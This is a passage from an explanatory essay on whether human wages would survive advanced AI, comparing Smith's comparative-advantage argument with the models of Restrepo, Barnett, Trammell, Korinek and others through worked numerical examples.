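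Hendrickson recognizes that none of this guarantees good pay. In his view, the theory offers little comfort if wages are only just enough to keep people alive. He then discusses whether falling wages would encourage firms to invest in new kinds of work for people.

### What the reply depends on

Smith reposted his article in 2026 with a new introduction, because most readers had taken him to mean that people will definitely have plentiful, high-paying jobs however good AI gets. He writes that he had only claimed this was possible, and that it depends on the total amount of AI being held down by limits that don't apply to people. The original had a section explaining that "possible" doesn't mean "guaranteed", although its headline made the claim sound stronger.

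The new introduction gives two examples of such limits, one on compute and one on the energy and land that data centers can use. Smith says both amount to restricting data centers, and that readers can see the post as an argument for laws that do so. His reply originally relied on a natural shortage of compute, so it now depends partly on governments creating a shortage.

The kind of limit on AI matters because people may need the same scarce resource to live and work. A shortage of chip factories makes AI expensive without making food expensive. But if energy is scarce, both AI and living cost more, so the scarcity that protects people's wages could also leave them unable to live on those wages.

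Smith thought there might be a natural limit of the right kind. He cited Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He reasoned that since energy prices haven't changed much, something specific to making chips must be causing the increase.

The blogger Steve Newman challenged this in emails published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why someone who cared only about increasing material wealth would spend anything on feeding and housing inefficient workers, when the same resources could go into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. He argued that even if each new factory costs more than the last, people can keep building them, or build more of the previous generation. Smith agreed about the factories, but said that whether investment in compute would eventually crowd out everything else "depends on technological considerations".

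Smith and Newman then agreed on most of the economics. People should have plenty of work if there is a natural limit on making and running AI, or a legal limit on the energy that goes to data centers. Without either, people would need income from something other than work, such as a share of the revenue from nationalized natural resources. Smith added that none of this would be necessary if there were still skills that only people had. Newman said he didn't expect a serious natural limit to appear, so their remaining disagreement is largely about how hard it is to build more compute.

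Even with the right kind of limit, people will keep their jobs only if wages can fall. In the doctor example, a minimum wage of $25 an hour would end the job once a gigaflop is worth only $100. A generous universal basic income could also lead people to turn down such low pay, as *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* notes.

Non-wage costs must also be low. The same post uses the researcher Carl Shulman's comparison of people with chimpanzees, which nobody employs because communicating with them and training them costs more than their work is worth. If the non-wage cost of a human doctor is $15 an hour, a clinic stops hiring once a gigaflop is worth less than $75, because a fifth of that is $15. According to the post, this condition is much easier for people to meet than being better than AI at something, though it gets harder as compute gets cheaper.

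People also need to be able to move to whatever work they are now relatively good at. That work may keep changing, and prices can change much faster than people can retrain. Smith worries that medicine could shift from people to AI, then back again ten years later when compute becomes scarcer. By then the medical schools would have declined, and training new doctors would take years.

Smith's more recent writing relies less on comparative advantage. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026) points out that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age is still close to its record high, and argues that AI may be creating new tasks for people. The high employment rate is evidence against the idea that AI is already causing mass unemployment. But it can't show what would happen if machines were better and cheaper at every task, because people still do many tasks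 better than machines.

### Would AI bother to trade with people?

Some critics think comparative advantage is the wrong way to think about very powerful AI. In *Comparative advantage and AI*, Simon Lermen argues that it doesn't always keep a much weaker party safe. People don't trade with ants, he writes. They take what ants have or leave them alone.

A commenter replies that people don't trade with ants or mosquitoes because they can't communicate or make agreements with them. If they could, the commenter says, people would happily supply mosquitoes with stored blood in return for never being bitten. This is a good answer to the claim that a large difference in power rules out trade, since AI systems can communicate with people. But a deal may be possible without being worth much, and other commenters say that an AI might do better by taking the space and energy that people use.

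*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies the assumption behind this dispute. In Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both countries can gain by specializing and trading instead of making everything themselves. Either can refuse a bad deal, so neither ends up worse off than it would be alone.

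If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, it would still make sense for each country to produce what it is relatively good at, but the ruler could keep all of the gains. Horses were in a similar position, since they could never refuse to work and live on their own instead.

People who ask whether firms would hire anyone usually assume that workers have legal rights, so a firm has to offer a deal they will accept. This assumption rules out conquest, but it doesn't guarantee that workers have a good alternative if they refuse. Portugal could feed itself without trading, but a city worker with no land or savings can't, and could be better off accepting even a very bad deal than refusing it.

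### The objection about pay

The strongest critics accept nearly all of the theory. Charles Dillon writes in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to get the most output, "not what anyone gets paid". Lermen insisted in the comments that it wouldn't apply to AI, and Dillon replied that it applies in basically every situation but that wages could go to zero anyway. In the doctor example, they would approach zero without reaching it. Dillon points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78% can't afford a healthy diet. These people have a comparative advantage in something, as everyone does, but it hasn't been enough to feed them properly.

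Smith writes, more encouragingly, that somewhere in the developed world there is probably a worker who is worse than you at every job skill and who still earns a decent living. Tabarrok once made a similar argument about low-skilled workers, whose wages rose over the centuries even as they competed with more and more people who were better at everything. He later decided that their wages rose mostly because technology and investment in equipment grew faster than the number of workers, rather than because of comparative advantage.

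Tabarrok also explains how people could become more productive and still earn less. When AI and people differ in what they are relatively good at, more AI lets each person specialize and produce more. But AI also makes the products people make more abundant, so their prices fall. Suppose a physiotherapist goes from 10 patients a day to 12, while the price of a session drops from $50 to $30. A day's work then brings in $360 instead of $500.

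Defenders of the reply sometimes focus on whether comparative advantage exists at all. A commenter on *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* explains that people would have none only if AI were ahead by exactly the same factor at every task. In the commenter's example, a person takes 1 minute to spell-check a document and 2 minutes to choose the colors for a chart, while an AI takes 1 microsecond (a millionth of a second) and 2 microseconds. The commenter is right that such an exact match is unlikely, but this matters less than it seems, because even with an exact match, an hour of the person's work saves 60 microseconds of the AI's time. If the AI rents for $1,000 an hour, the time saved is worth less than two thousandths of a cent.

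If the AI instead takes 4 microseconds to choose the colors, the person has a comparative advantage in choosing colors. An hour of that work saves 120 microseconds of the AI's time, so specializing doubles the person's pay, to a little over three thousandths of a cent. For the person to earn even $1 an hour, the AI would have to rent for $30 million an hour.

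## What wages would be if computers could copy every skill

How much a wage of a few thousandths of a cent an hour can buy depends on prices, and cheap machines would lower prices as well as wages. Restrepo models an economy where computers can copy every human skill. In this model, people still find work, and an hour of their time is worth as much as the compute it saves. Their share of total income shrinks toward zero, but their average pay never falls below what people earned before AI. The result about average pay holds only if nothing else, such as land, is scarce.

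### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo's first premise is that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. This is weaker than uniform dominance because the amount may be enormous, so a machine that can do a job might still cost more than a person. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of their compute. Where customers value a human touch, he assumes that enough extra compute makes up for its absence.

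The second premise is that the world's stock of compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. Compute is often measured in *flops*, the number of arithmetic operations computers can do each second. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's total grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ flops, and that it could one day reach 10⁵⁴.

*Bottleneck work* is work the economy can't keep growing without. Output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, and advancing science. The amount of *supplementary work* can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its value rising forever. People may value this work highly, but a shortage of it wouldn't stop growth. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer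 support and perhaps academic economics. All these examples are guesses, because which work is a bottleneck depends on what people will want in the future.

### How labor and compute become one resource

For each kind of work, the model has the equation

*X = L + Q / α*

*X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the hours people spend on it, *Q* is the compute machines use on it, and *α* is the compute needed to match one human hour.

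In an imaginary economy, people buy only meals, and each meal needs an hour of farming and an hour of cooking. Copying an hour of farming takes 2 units of compute, and copying an hour of cooking takes 8. If people cook for 10 hours and machines use 64 units of compute on cooking, the economy gets 10 + 64/8, or 18, hours of cooking. Both kinds of work are bottlenecks, because no amount of farming makes up for a lack of cooking.

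Once machines do both jobs, an hour of human cooking is interchangeable with 8 units of compute, so the economy behaves as if it had a single resource. With 100 units of compute and 10 hours of human cooking, it has the equivalent of 180 units. A meal takes 10 units (2 for farming and 8 for cooking), so the economy makes 18 meals.

The *compute-equivalent* of a skill, or *CEU*, is the compute needed to copy an hour of the most compute-hungry work that a person with that skill can do. For someone who can farm and cook, it is 8. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

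*Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU × H)*

Here *Q* is all the machine compute in the economy, *H* is the hours available from people with each skill, and *Σ* adds up over all skills. *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, a tenth of a meal in the example. Restrepo assumes constant returns, so *A* stays the same however much compute there is.

In a competitive market, people earn what they add to output:

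*wage = A × CEU*

A cook earns 0.8 of a meal an hour. This is the wage ceiling from the hiring rule when the non-wage cost is zero and the price of compute depends on what compute can make.

The dollar price of compute doesn't change what this wage can buy. If a unit of compute costs $10, the cook earns $80 an hour and a meal costs $100. If a unit costs one cent, the cook earns 8 cents an hour and a meal costs 10 cents. Likewise, the doctor's pay in Smith's example could fall from $200 an hour to $1 without making the doctor poorer, if the price of everything the doctor buys fell by the same proportion.

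Better machines don't necessarily lower the wage either. If they become ten times as efficient at both jobs, a meal takes 1 unit of compute, an hour of human cooking saves 0.8 units, and the cook still earns 0.8 of a meal. The wage does fall if machines improve mainly at the job people were best placed to do. If farming still takes 2 units but cooking now takes only 2 as well, a meal takes 4 units and an hour of anyone's work is worth half a meal.

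Everyone in the model finds work partly because wages are the only cost of employing people. If a cook saved 8 units of compute an hour but wasted 9 by delaying machines, the cook wouldn't be worth hiring at any wage, however cheap compute became.

### Why machines wouldn't leave people a job of their own

Anyone who owns more than 20 units of compute will use some of it for cooking, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that machines should farm and people should cook. Ten hours of human cooking makes only 10 meals. Machines need 20 units of compute to do the farming for those meals, and any more farming would produce food that nobody has time to cook. Restrepo makes the same point with bread and wine in the slides *We Wont Be Missed*. If machines made only bread and people made only wine, the amount of bread would keep growing but the amount of wine would not.

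The reasoning applies to any bottleneck. If only people did the work, the amount done would stay fixed. An extra hour of it would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth more than the compute needed to copy it. Machines would then start doing it too.

This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Restrepo points out that with two countries and two goods, the theory predicts only that at least one country specializes. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Machines are like the large country here, so they both cook and farm. An hour of cooking sells for four times as much as an hour of farming because it takes four times as much compute. People are like the small country. They specialize in cooking, where they have a comparative advantage, because it pays them 0.8 of a meal an hour and farming pays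 0.2.

### Work that stays human

Supplementary work is the exception. Suppose the economy also has potters, and that copying an hour of pottery takes 20 units of compute, enough to make 2 meals. When all the potters are working, customers will pay 1.5 meals for another hour of pottery. Nobody will use compute for it, because the same 20 units could make 2 meals instead. So the potters do all the pottery and earn 1.5 meals an hour, which is less than *A × CEU*.

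If half of the potters retired, the price of an hour of a potter's work might rise to 2 meals. At that price machines would start making pots, and the remaining potters' pay would stop rising. Restrepo argues that some work stays human because so many people do it that their labor is too cheap to be worth automating. Potters may still earn more than cooks, because pottery is harder to copy, but their pay doesn't keep growing with the economy.

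Restrepo describes it only as an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work might never be automated, because compute would go to more pressing things such as fusion energy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction. How likely it is depends on how much of today's work is supplementary and how much compute it would take to copy that work, and Restrepo's paper estimates neither.

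In *Discussion*, a published commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that output can grow without limit if machines can do enough kinds of work, even if they can't do all of them. They think most of the paper's results would hold even if some jobs, such as professional sport, were impossible to copy.

### The labor share

Suppose people in the meal economy work 10 hours in total and machines can do both jobs. The table shows what happens as compute grows.

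| Machine compute | Meals made | Meals paid to workers | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 108 | 8 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1,008 | 8 | 0.8% |

Workers earn more than they did without machines, but their pay then stays the same while nearly all of the growth goes to the owners of compute. In the last row, output would fall only from 1,008 meals to 1,000 if everyone stopped working. The paper's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to this small loss. By contrast, Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse.

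To gauge roughly how far away this is, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ flops. Eight billion brains would then perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ flops. The paper puts the world's machines at 10²¹ flops, so machine compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match people. Elsewhere the paper starts the range at 10¹⁵ flops per brain, which would lower the first figure to 8,000. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ flops as the total for all human brains, which would mean machines were already a thousand times ahead.

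The figure for machines is out of date because it is based on an estimate for early 2023. The research organization Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the speed of one H100 as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 20 million can do about 4 × 10²² a second. That is 40 times Restrepo's figure, which narrows the gap with people to between 2,000-fold and 200,000-fold. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI counts low-precision operations and uses the chips' rated speeds.

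Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling each year, it will match people's between 2032 and 2037. But growth may be slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match people's between 2034 and 2039.

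Counting operations may also understate what the chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that raw computing speed grew only 2.6-fold while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Once computers match the combined computing power of human brains, labor's share of income in the model is at most half. If computing power kept tripling every year, four more years would cut that share to about 1%. These dates are a poor guide to when labor's share would actually fall, because the formula applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work. A brain's flops are also only a rough estimate of the compute needed to copy someone's work, which could be much higher or lower.

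Wages can rise in a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, because the level of technology, *Z*, multiplies both output and wages. If compute grows at a rate *g*, technology and wages grow at *g / β* and output grows at *g + g / β*, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and *β* is 3, output grows by 40% a year and wages by 10%. Wages would then double about every seven years, even as the labor share went to zero.

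### The no-AI zone

Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level in an economy with no AI. The proof imagines a zone where people work as they did before:

1. Before AI, labor is the only input, so all output goes to wages. Call the average wage *W₀*.
2. After AI arrives, a small group of workers with the same mix of skills as everyone else moves to a zone without AI. Because of constant returns, a small group can produce as much per person as the whole economy once did, which is *W₀*.
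3. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to output. In a competitive market that equals their new average wage, *W₁*.
4. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move can't increase the total. *W₁* is therefore at least as high as *W₀*.

In the meal economy, people working alone needed two hours to make a meal, so they earned half a meal an hour. Competition makes the price of a meal equal to its cost. Machines therefore can't do both farming and cooking for less than half a meal per hour of human work replaced, because a meal would then cost less than one meal to make. Machines could be cheaper at every task when they first appear, but once prices have adjusted, they can't be if an hour's pay still buys as much as it used to.

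The guarantee applies only to the average wage. Suppose farmers can't cook, cooks can't farm, each group works 5 hours, and everyone earns half a meal an hour. Machines then raise the cooks' pay to 0.8 of a meal an hour and lower the farmers' to 0.2. Total wages are still 5 meals, but the farmers have lost 60% of their income.

The proof fails if land or energy is also scarce. The workers in the zone need fields, and the AI economy may have a very profitable use for them. Moving the workers then costs the rest of the economy the rent on the fields as well as the workers' wages, so the proof shows only that wages and rent together can't fall. If the original 5 meals were 4 in wages and 1 in rent, they could become 1 in wages and 4 in rent. Workers who owned land would be fine, but the others could lose most of their income. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks the possible harm is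 limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, a forecast the proof doesn't support.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo compares two extreme routes to full automation. On the first, AI learns to do the work early but compute is scarce. Firms automate the jobs that take the least compute first, which in the example means farming. People who farm gradually move to cooking. Their wages slip for a while as compute gets cheaper, then recover after everyone has moved. Machines start to cook only when a cook's wage has risen to the cost of copying the work. Nobody's pay drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. (This assumes that all work is bottleneck work, and that using more compute in one kind of work makes labor more valuable in the others.)

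On the second route, compute is plentiful but the algorithms for some jobs are missing, so firms automate each job as soon as its algorithm is found. Suppose the meal economy has 10,000 units of compute, and machines can farm but not cook. People spend all 10 hours cooking and make 10 meals. Cooking is the only scarce input, so they earn one meal an hour, twice as much as before AI. Then someone works out how to automate cooking. Output rises from 10 meals to 1,008, and the wage falls from 1 meal an hour to 0.8.

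On this route, the last step always lowers pay because the workers have no other job to move to. Until then, they earn a premium because nobody can copy their skill. Inequality can therefore be high in the meantime, with large premiums for people whose work AI can't yet do and sudden losses for everyone else.

This supports one of the main criticisms from Thompson and colleagues. The no-AI zone compares full automation with no automation, but people already live with partial automation. A cook who now earns a whole meal an hour is worse off after full automation, even though the new wage is higher than what cooks earned before there were any machines. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the tasks that needed the most expertise.

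Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The price rise fits the sudden route better than the gradual one, although a temporary shortage could also explain it. On the gradual route, compute steadily loses value as it becomes more plentiful. Its value can jump only on the sudden route, when AI learns to do something new.

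In other cases, cost holds automation back. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that firms would still have good reason to employ people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues expect that, in practice, cost will slow the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities will slow that of others.

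### What could remove the floor

Wages stay up in the model because another unit of compute is always worth something. This follows from the assumption of constant returns, which Thompson and colleagues think may be too strong. Human work can't easily create some inputs, such as rare earth minerals. If a shortage of these inputs stops output from growing, extra compute adds little, and so does a person whose work saves compute.

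They also point out that Restrepo's equation goes all the way from work to people's well-being, so it requires constant returns in what people want as well as in what they can produce. But people who become ten times richer don't buy ten times as much of everything. They spend a larger share on things like health care and education, they can have enough of some goods, and they compete for others that only a few people can have.

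The effect on workers depends on why compute loses its value. If everyone had all the meals they wanted, more compute would be worth nothing, and no firm would pay a cook anything. But meals would also be free, so cooks wouldn't need wages to eat. If a shortage of land limited production instead, compute and labor could lose their value while food stayed expensive.

Thompson and colleagues also worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then earn less than their marginal product, which is what they add to output. The no-AI zone offers no protection against this, because the proof assumes that wages equal marginal product. Workers would also have little leverage, since a strike by every worker in the economy with 10,000 units of compute would reduce output by less than 1%. To share the income from compute more widely, Restrepo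 mentions a universal income and treating compute as a public resource.

The remaining criticism is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues note that annual improvements in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite estimates that, for language models between 2014 and 2023, better hardware had the same effect as a 45-fold increase in compute, and better algorithms the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase. Most of the progress, by these estimates, came from spending more. Spending can't keep multiplying for long. Epoch AI expects it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and thinks it could keep growing at its recent rate only if AI sped up the economy dramatically.

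If compute stopped growing, some bottleneck work could still be done only by people. With fewer than 20 units of compute, for example, machines in the meal economy would farm but never cook. That would protect the labor share but wouldn't raise pay, because for any given set of algorithms in Restrepo's model, more compute never lowers total wages. Limits on data centers, which Smith suggests as a way to protect workers, therefore wouldn't raise total wages in this model. They could help only if machines and people competed for something else, such as land or energy.

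## Whether wages would cover the cost of living

Economists who expect people to find work at some wage still disagree about whether that wage would cover food and housing. Restrepo's proof that average pay can't fall below its pre-AI level holds only if no other resource, such as land, is scarce. Barnett thinks that some essential resource will always be scarce and that wages could therefore fall below what people need to survive.

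### Barnett's argument

Barnett uses a *Cobb-Douglas production function*, a standard formula for how an economy turns inputs into output:

*Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c*

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Barnett reasons that a second, identical Earth would produce as much as the first.

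In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labor, which is

*wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b × W^c*

Because *a* is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage if nothing else changes. AGI can do everything people do, so each new AGI adds to the supply of labor. The table shows the effect with exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| What grows | Change in wages | Productivity rise that would cancel it |
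|---|---|---|
| Labor, 10 times | −60% | 151% |
| Labor and capital, 10 times | −21% | 26% |
| Labor and capital, 1,000 times | −50% | 100% |

Barnett thinks labor could grow much faster than capital at first. AGI is software, so it can multiply as fast as companies make hardware. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would take extensive planning and slow permitting. But AGIs could also help build infrastructure and do research, so Barnett expects capital and technology to grow too.

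Even if capital keeps up with labor, wages fall by 21% in the example because ten times as many workers and machines share the same land. Scarce farmland similarly kept most people poor for thousands of years. Technology improved slowly, so population growth pushed wages down to subsistence. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose.

AGI could speed up innovation further, and Barnett thinks this might keep wages high for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AGIs and machines to the same land lowers wages again.

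In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. AGIs don't need food, so their numbers could keep growing after wages fell below what a person can live on. The lower limit on wages would be the cost of the energy an AGI uses. Barnett expects this to be less than the cost of keeping a person alive for the same amount of work, partly because AGIs don't get tired.

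In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. In both guesses, he allowed for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer human workers, and a period when people don't trust AGIs to manage things.

The formula suggests that limited land would push wages down slowly. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year, and the most they could earn after AGI is $3,000, a fall of 95%. If only labor grows, it has to grow about 1,800-fold to cause this. If labor and capital grow together, they have to grow about 10 trillion-fold, even with no new technology. Barnett also says the limits of innovation are still far away. His guess for the next 20 years therefore depends mostly on AGIs multiplying much faster than factories, roads and power lines.

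### Where wages settle when land is scarce

Barnett's formula doesn't cover how many machines people would choose to build. In their research review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy with a fixed amount of land in which owners keep investing in machines as long as the returns are high enough. Adding machines lowers the return on each one, so the return eventually settles at the level savers require. If a person and a machine are perfect substitutes, the person's wage settles too.

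For example, suppose a robot that does one person's work costs $40,000, and owners need to earn 15% of that each year to cover interest and wear. They keep building robots until each one earns only $6,000 a year, so a person who does the same work also earns $6,000. If the robot costs $10,000, the person earns $1,500.

Better technology doesn't raise this wage for long. It temporarily raises the return on each robot, so owners build more robots until the return falls back to 15%. Total output can still grow quickly, but the gains go to the owners of land and robots. This casts doubt on the idea that rapid innovation will protect wages, because faster improvements in technology make it worth building more robots.

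Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of total income, and that this share isn't noticeably rising. With an exponent of 0.05 for land instead of 0.1, ten times as much labor and capital would cut wages by 11% instead of 21%. This calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that land's share of income never changes. If machines can't easily make up for a shortage of some resource, its share rises as the economy grows, and the shortage eventually stops growth. How much land matters depends on how long the economy takes to reach that point.

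### Why the effect of full automation is ambiguous

Trammell's analysis of full automation assumes that machines become plentiful and very productive while the technology that makes people productive stays the same. The effect on wages then depends on how well machines can replace people and how much output grows when labor and capital both double.

| If labor and capital double, output | Machines replace people but still work slightly better alongside them | Machines are perfect substitutes for people |
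|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Output might less than double if natural resources are scarce, as in Barnett's argument, or more than double if a larger economy lets people and firms specialize more. Trammell thinks both effects are currently weak, so the middle row is a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's.

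In that row, even a slight benefit from working together can make wages soar. One of Trammell's examples is

*Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²*

Here *A* measures how productive technology makes capital, and *B* measures how productive it makes labor. If *B*, *L* and *AK* are all 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2. If *AK* rises to 100, output is 121 and the wage is 11. If it rises to 10,000, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. Labor's share of income falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%, but workers are much better paid, even though machines in this example can produce everything without people.

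With perfect substitutes, the formula becomes *Y = AK + BL*, and the wage is *B* however many machines there are. To work out whether *B* is above or below today's wage, Trammell compares robots with immigrants who have the same skills as everyone else. Under constant returns, a larger population doesn't lower wages once there is enough equipment for everyone. Robots don't lower wages either if their extra output pays for enough equipment. Wages rise if building a robot takes a lot of capital compared with the equipment that people and robots use, and fall if it takes very little. If equipment earns a third of income, an eightfold increase in the capital needed to build a robot doubles the wage.

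Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if investors move their money from workers' tools to robots. Suppose a carpentry workshop earns its investors 10% a year on their tools, and robots that work alone start to earn 20%. Investors stop replacing worn-out tools and buy robots until the few remaining tools also earn 20%. With fewer tools, the carpenters produce less, so their pay falls. Restrepo's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that labor was the only input before AI.

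Trammell and Korinek call this *labor-depleting* technology. In their model, if a third of income in the part of the economy where people work goes to equipment, making robots four times as productive halves wages. Wages would hold steady only if the technology people work with doubled in productivity over the same period. If nearly all research goes into improving robots, which might be profitable once machines can do everything, wages could keep falling.

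In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett said its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly the ones he himself had described. Trammell agreed, but thought it was also important that capital might move away from human work. Another reader was puzzled that Barnett had made wages below subsistence sound fairly likely, while Trammell had made even falling wages seem to require an odd combination of conditions. Barnett replied that he found the conditions plausible. Trammell said he wasn't taking a stand on how likely they were, but that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett about wages because capital could move from tools to robots.

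### How wages might change along the way

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines learn to do more tasks. It divides all work into very small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines first learn the tasks that need the least compute, and doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing less of another.

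Automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later, too many people compete for too few of these tasks. Eventually it makes sense for some people to do the same tasks as machines, and an hour of work then earns no more than the unit of capital that could replace it.

In one example with ten units of capital for every unit of labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%, even though only people can do the remaining tasks.

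Investment can delay the collapse, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. The outcome depends on whether machines accumulate faster than they learn new tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines learn | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
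| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse and then stop falling, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. With the paper's settings, wages end about 64% below where they started, which would cut a $60,000 salary to about $21,000. That would be a disaster for many families, but it is well above subsistence.

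Wages end up lower if the economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Korinek and Suh assume that this resource earns 10% of income and find that wages peak after about 10 years, even under business as usual. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, and the wage then falls toward the return that savers require plus the rate at which capital wears out. In the model's units, that sum is 0.14, less than a third of the final wage of 0.5 in the AGI scenarios.

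The estimated size of the wage collapse isn't reliable. Trammell calls the calculation of the final wage "misguided" because different versions of the formula can fit today's economy yet imply completely different wages once machines can do everything. Korinek accepts this in the review he wrote with Trammell. They agree that wages are likely to rise at first, and say that whether wages later fall depends on exactly how full automation happens.

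In the current summary of their paper, Korinek and Suh say that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. In March 2024, they said this depended on how many very complex tasks there are. They still predict that wages will collapse at full automation.

The newer *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030 and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Pay in cognitive jobs, such as management and office work, is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in all other jobs is 34% higher, because people in those jobs do work that the model assumes AI can't. They would lose that advantage under full automation.

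### A smaller share of a larger economy

A smaller labor share can still mean higher pay if output grows enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that this is the likely result of more automation in rich countries. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they study, though they don't give a figure for the level itself. For the United States, they find that cutting the labor share by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They estimate that the falling labor share accounts for about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019.

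The estimates depend on the units used to measure capital, which is a serious weakness. For a country with a labor share of 60% and $200 of capital for each hour worked in a year, the simplest version of the formula implies that cutting the labor share by 1% raises wages by about 2.2%. If the same capital is entered as 0.2 thousand dollars, the formula implies that wages fall by about 2%. A country's wages can't depend on whether economists count in dollars or thousands of dollars, so the estimates are weak evidence that more automation would raise pay.

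Even if the estimates are right, they apply only to somewhat more automation, while full automation would push the labor share toward zero. If capital per worker is fixed, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point further cuts in the labor share must lower pay. But full automation would also greatly increase capital per worker, which changes the labor share at which wages are highest. We therefore can't use Autor and Kausik's theorem to determine whether wages would end up higher or lower than they are now.

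They also point out that a higher average wage could hide losses in some industries. They expect wages to fall if the labor share is shrinking because firms have more market power, since output then doesn't rise to make up for the smaller share.

### Competition for land and energy

Whether a low wage is enough to live on depends on prices, which cheap machines would also lower. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that even a shoemaker competing with a machine might therefore buy more with an hour's work.

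This works for things that machines can make more of, but not for land or anything that needs a lot of it. Barnett worries that AGIs and people could compete for the same land, because companies could use it to run computers instead of to grow food.

Suppose it takes half an acre to feed one person, and companies will pay $20,000 a year to rent an acre for solar panels and computers. Farmers have to pay as much or lose the land, so the land for one person's food costs $10,000 a year. Someone who earns $6,000 a year can't afford to eat, even if shoes, phones and medical advice are almost free. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the companies outbid the farmers when their customers will pay more for what the computers do than hungry people can pay for food.

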